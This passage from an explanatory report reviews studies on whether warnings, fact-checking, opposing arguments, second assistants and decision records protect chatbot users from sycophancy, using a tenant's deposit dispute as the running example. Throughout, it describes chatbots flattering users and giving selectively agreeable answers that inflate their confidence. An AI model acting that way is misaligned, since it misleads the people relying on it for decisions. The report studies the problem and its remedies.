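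The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their intention to use it again by 0.11 to 0.15. People's belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 to 0.09, which could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the results can't rule out a reduction of that size.

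Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons. The warnings didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and sycophancy may influence people through that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots mislead others but doubt that it happens to them. A warning could even make people think they understand the system well enough to be safe. Chandra and colleagues' simulated informed user did much better, but it had exact information about how the assistant chose its sycophantic replies, and a banner gives real users far less.

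Even people who notice some of an AI's errors may keep relying on it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, about 81% of people noticed that the AI made mistakes, yet many still relied on it. Someone can know that an adviser is sometimes wrong and still miss a particular mistake.

Some users develop their own remedies. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who spotted sycophancy partly from flattering words. Some gave the chatbot a different persona, and others had it write instructions to counter its own sycophancy. Several had independently worked out tips that Anthropic gives users, such as using neutral language, starting a new conversation and checking other sources. These accounts don't show whether the remedies improve users' decisions.

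In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students. 67% said they double-check information before acting on it, though people may overstate how carefully they check. Their trust in chatbots had no detectable relationship with how much they said they checked. If that is generally true, a warning that lowers trust won't necessarily make people check more.

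Checking also works poorly against selective evidence. The tenant could confirm that landlords may not charge for ordinary wear and still not learn that a change of colour doesn't count as ordinary wear. They also need to look for what the answer left out.

Lessons about AI have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson did not reduce people's reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

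### Opposing arguments, second assistants and past results

A user can ask the assistant to argue against their view, but this reveals the view. In the number-rule experiment, contrary examples lowered people's confidence but helped them much less than random ones did. The tenant would therefore do better to ask for the main rules on both sides before revealing an opinion. Objections can be useful once the tenant has an independent answer to compare them with.

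A second assistant helps most if it hasn't seen the user's view or the first assistant's answer. Gor and colleagues' quiz teams did much better after seeing answers from two AI agents, but no team worked with only one, so the study doesn't show how much the second agent added. A new conversation with the same chatbot can remove the influence of the tenant's earlier messages, but the chatbot may still lack the same legal knowledge. A different model might have that knowledge, though two models can also share errors.

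Users could also learn from a record of their own decisions. After He and colleagues' tutorial, people who had overrated themselves judged their performance more accurately, but they weren't clearly better at using correct advice. Telling users how accurate the assistant is may also do little. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and were told it was right 68% of the time. They changed their own predictions in only a minority of cases.

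A record also has to be fairly long. Suppose a user feels 90% sure whenever the assistant agrees but is right only 76% of the time. Over 20 such decisions, a well-calibrated person who felt 90% sure would get about 18 right, and this user about 15. The chance of getting 15 or fewer right is only 4% for the well-calibrated person and 54% for this user, so 20 decisions would reveal the problem only about half the time. The record should separate out the decisions in which the assistant agreed, because those are the ones where sycophancy inflates confidence. Such a record would suit a claims office that soon learns how its cases turn out, but not a tenant who has one deposit dispute every few years.

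### Who can use each measure, and how long it takes

The times in this table are rough estimates for a decision like the tenant's, not measurements.

| Measure | Effect in tests with people | Who can apply it | Extra time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | More accurate first judgements; mixed results for final accuracy | A user; a workplace, as a rule; a designer, by hiding the advice until the user has answered | About a minute |
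| Leave one's view out of the question | No detectable gain in final accuracy from training people to do it | A user; a designer, by rewriting the question automatically | A minute or two, or a few seconds if automatic |
| Warn about sycophancy | Lower trust; no reliable change in influence | A designer | Almost none |
| Ask for evidence against one's view | Lower confidence; no clear gain in accuracy | A user; a designer | Two to five minutes |
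| Consult a second assistant | Higher accuracy with two AI agents, but no test against one | A user; a workplace | Two to five minutes |
| Keep a record of results | More accurate self-assessment; no clear gain in using advice | A workplace; a designer | A minute, and another once the result is known |

Checking disagreements takes most of the time in the private procedure. Suppose each check takes 20 minutes. In the example, deciding privately leads to a check in 38% of cases, which averages about eight minutes per decision, compared with three minutes if the tenant reveals the answer. Writing a neutral question might add two minutes. The private procedure would then take about seven minutes longer per decision and prevent about 14 mistakes in every 100 decisions, or one for roughly every 45 minutes of extra work. That is a good use of time for a £1,000 deposit, but not for a decision with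 little at stake.
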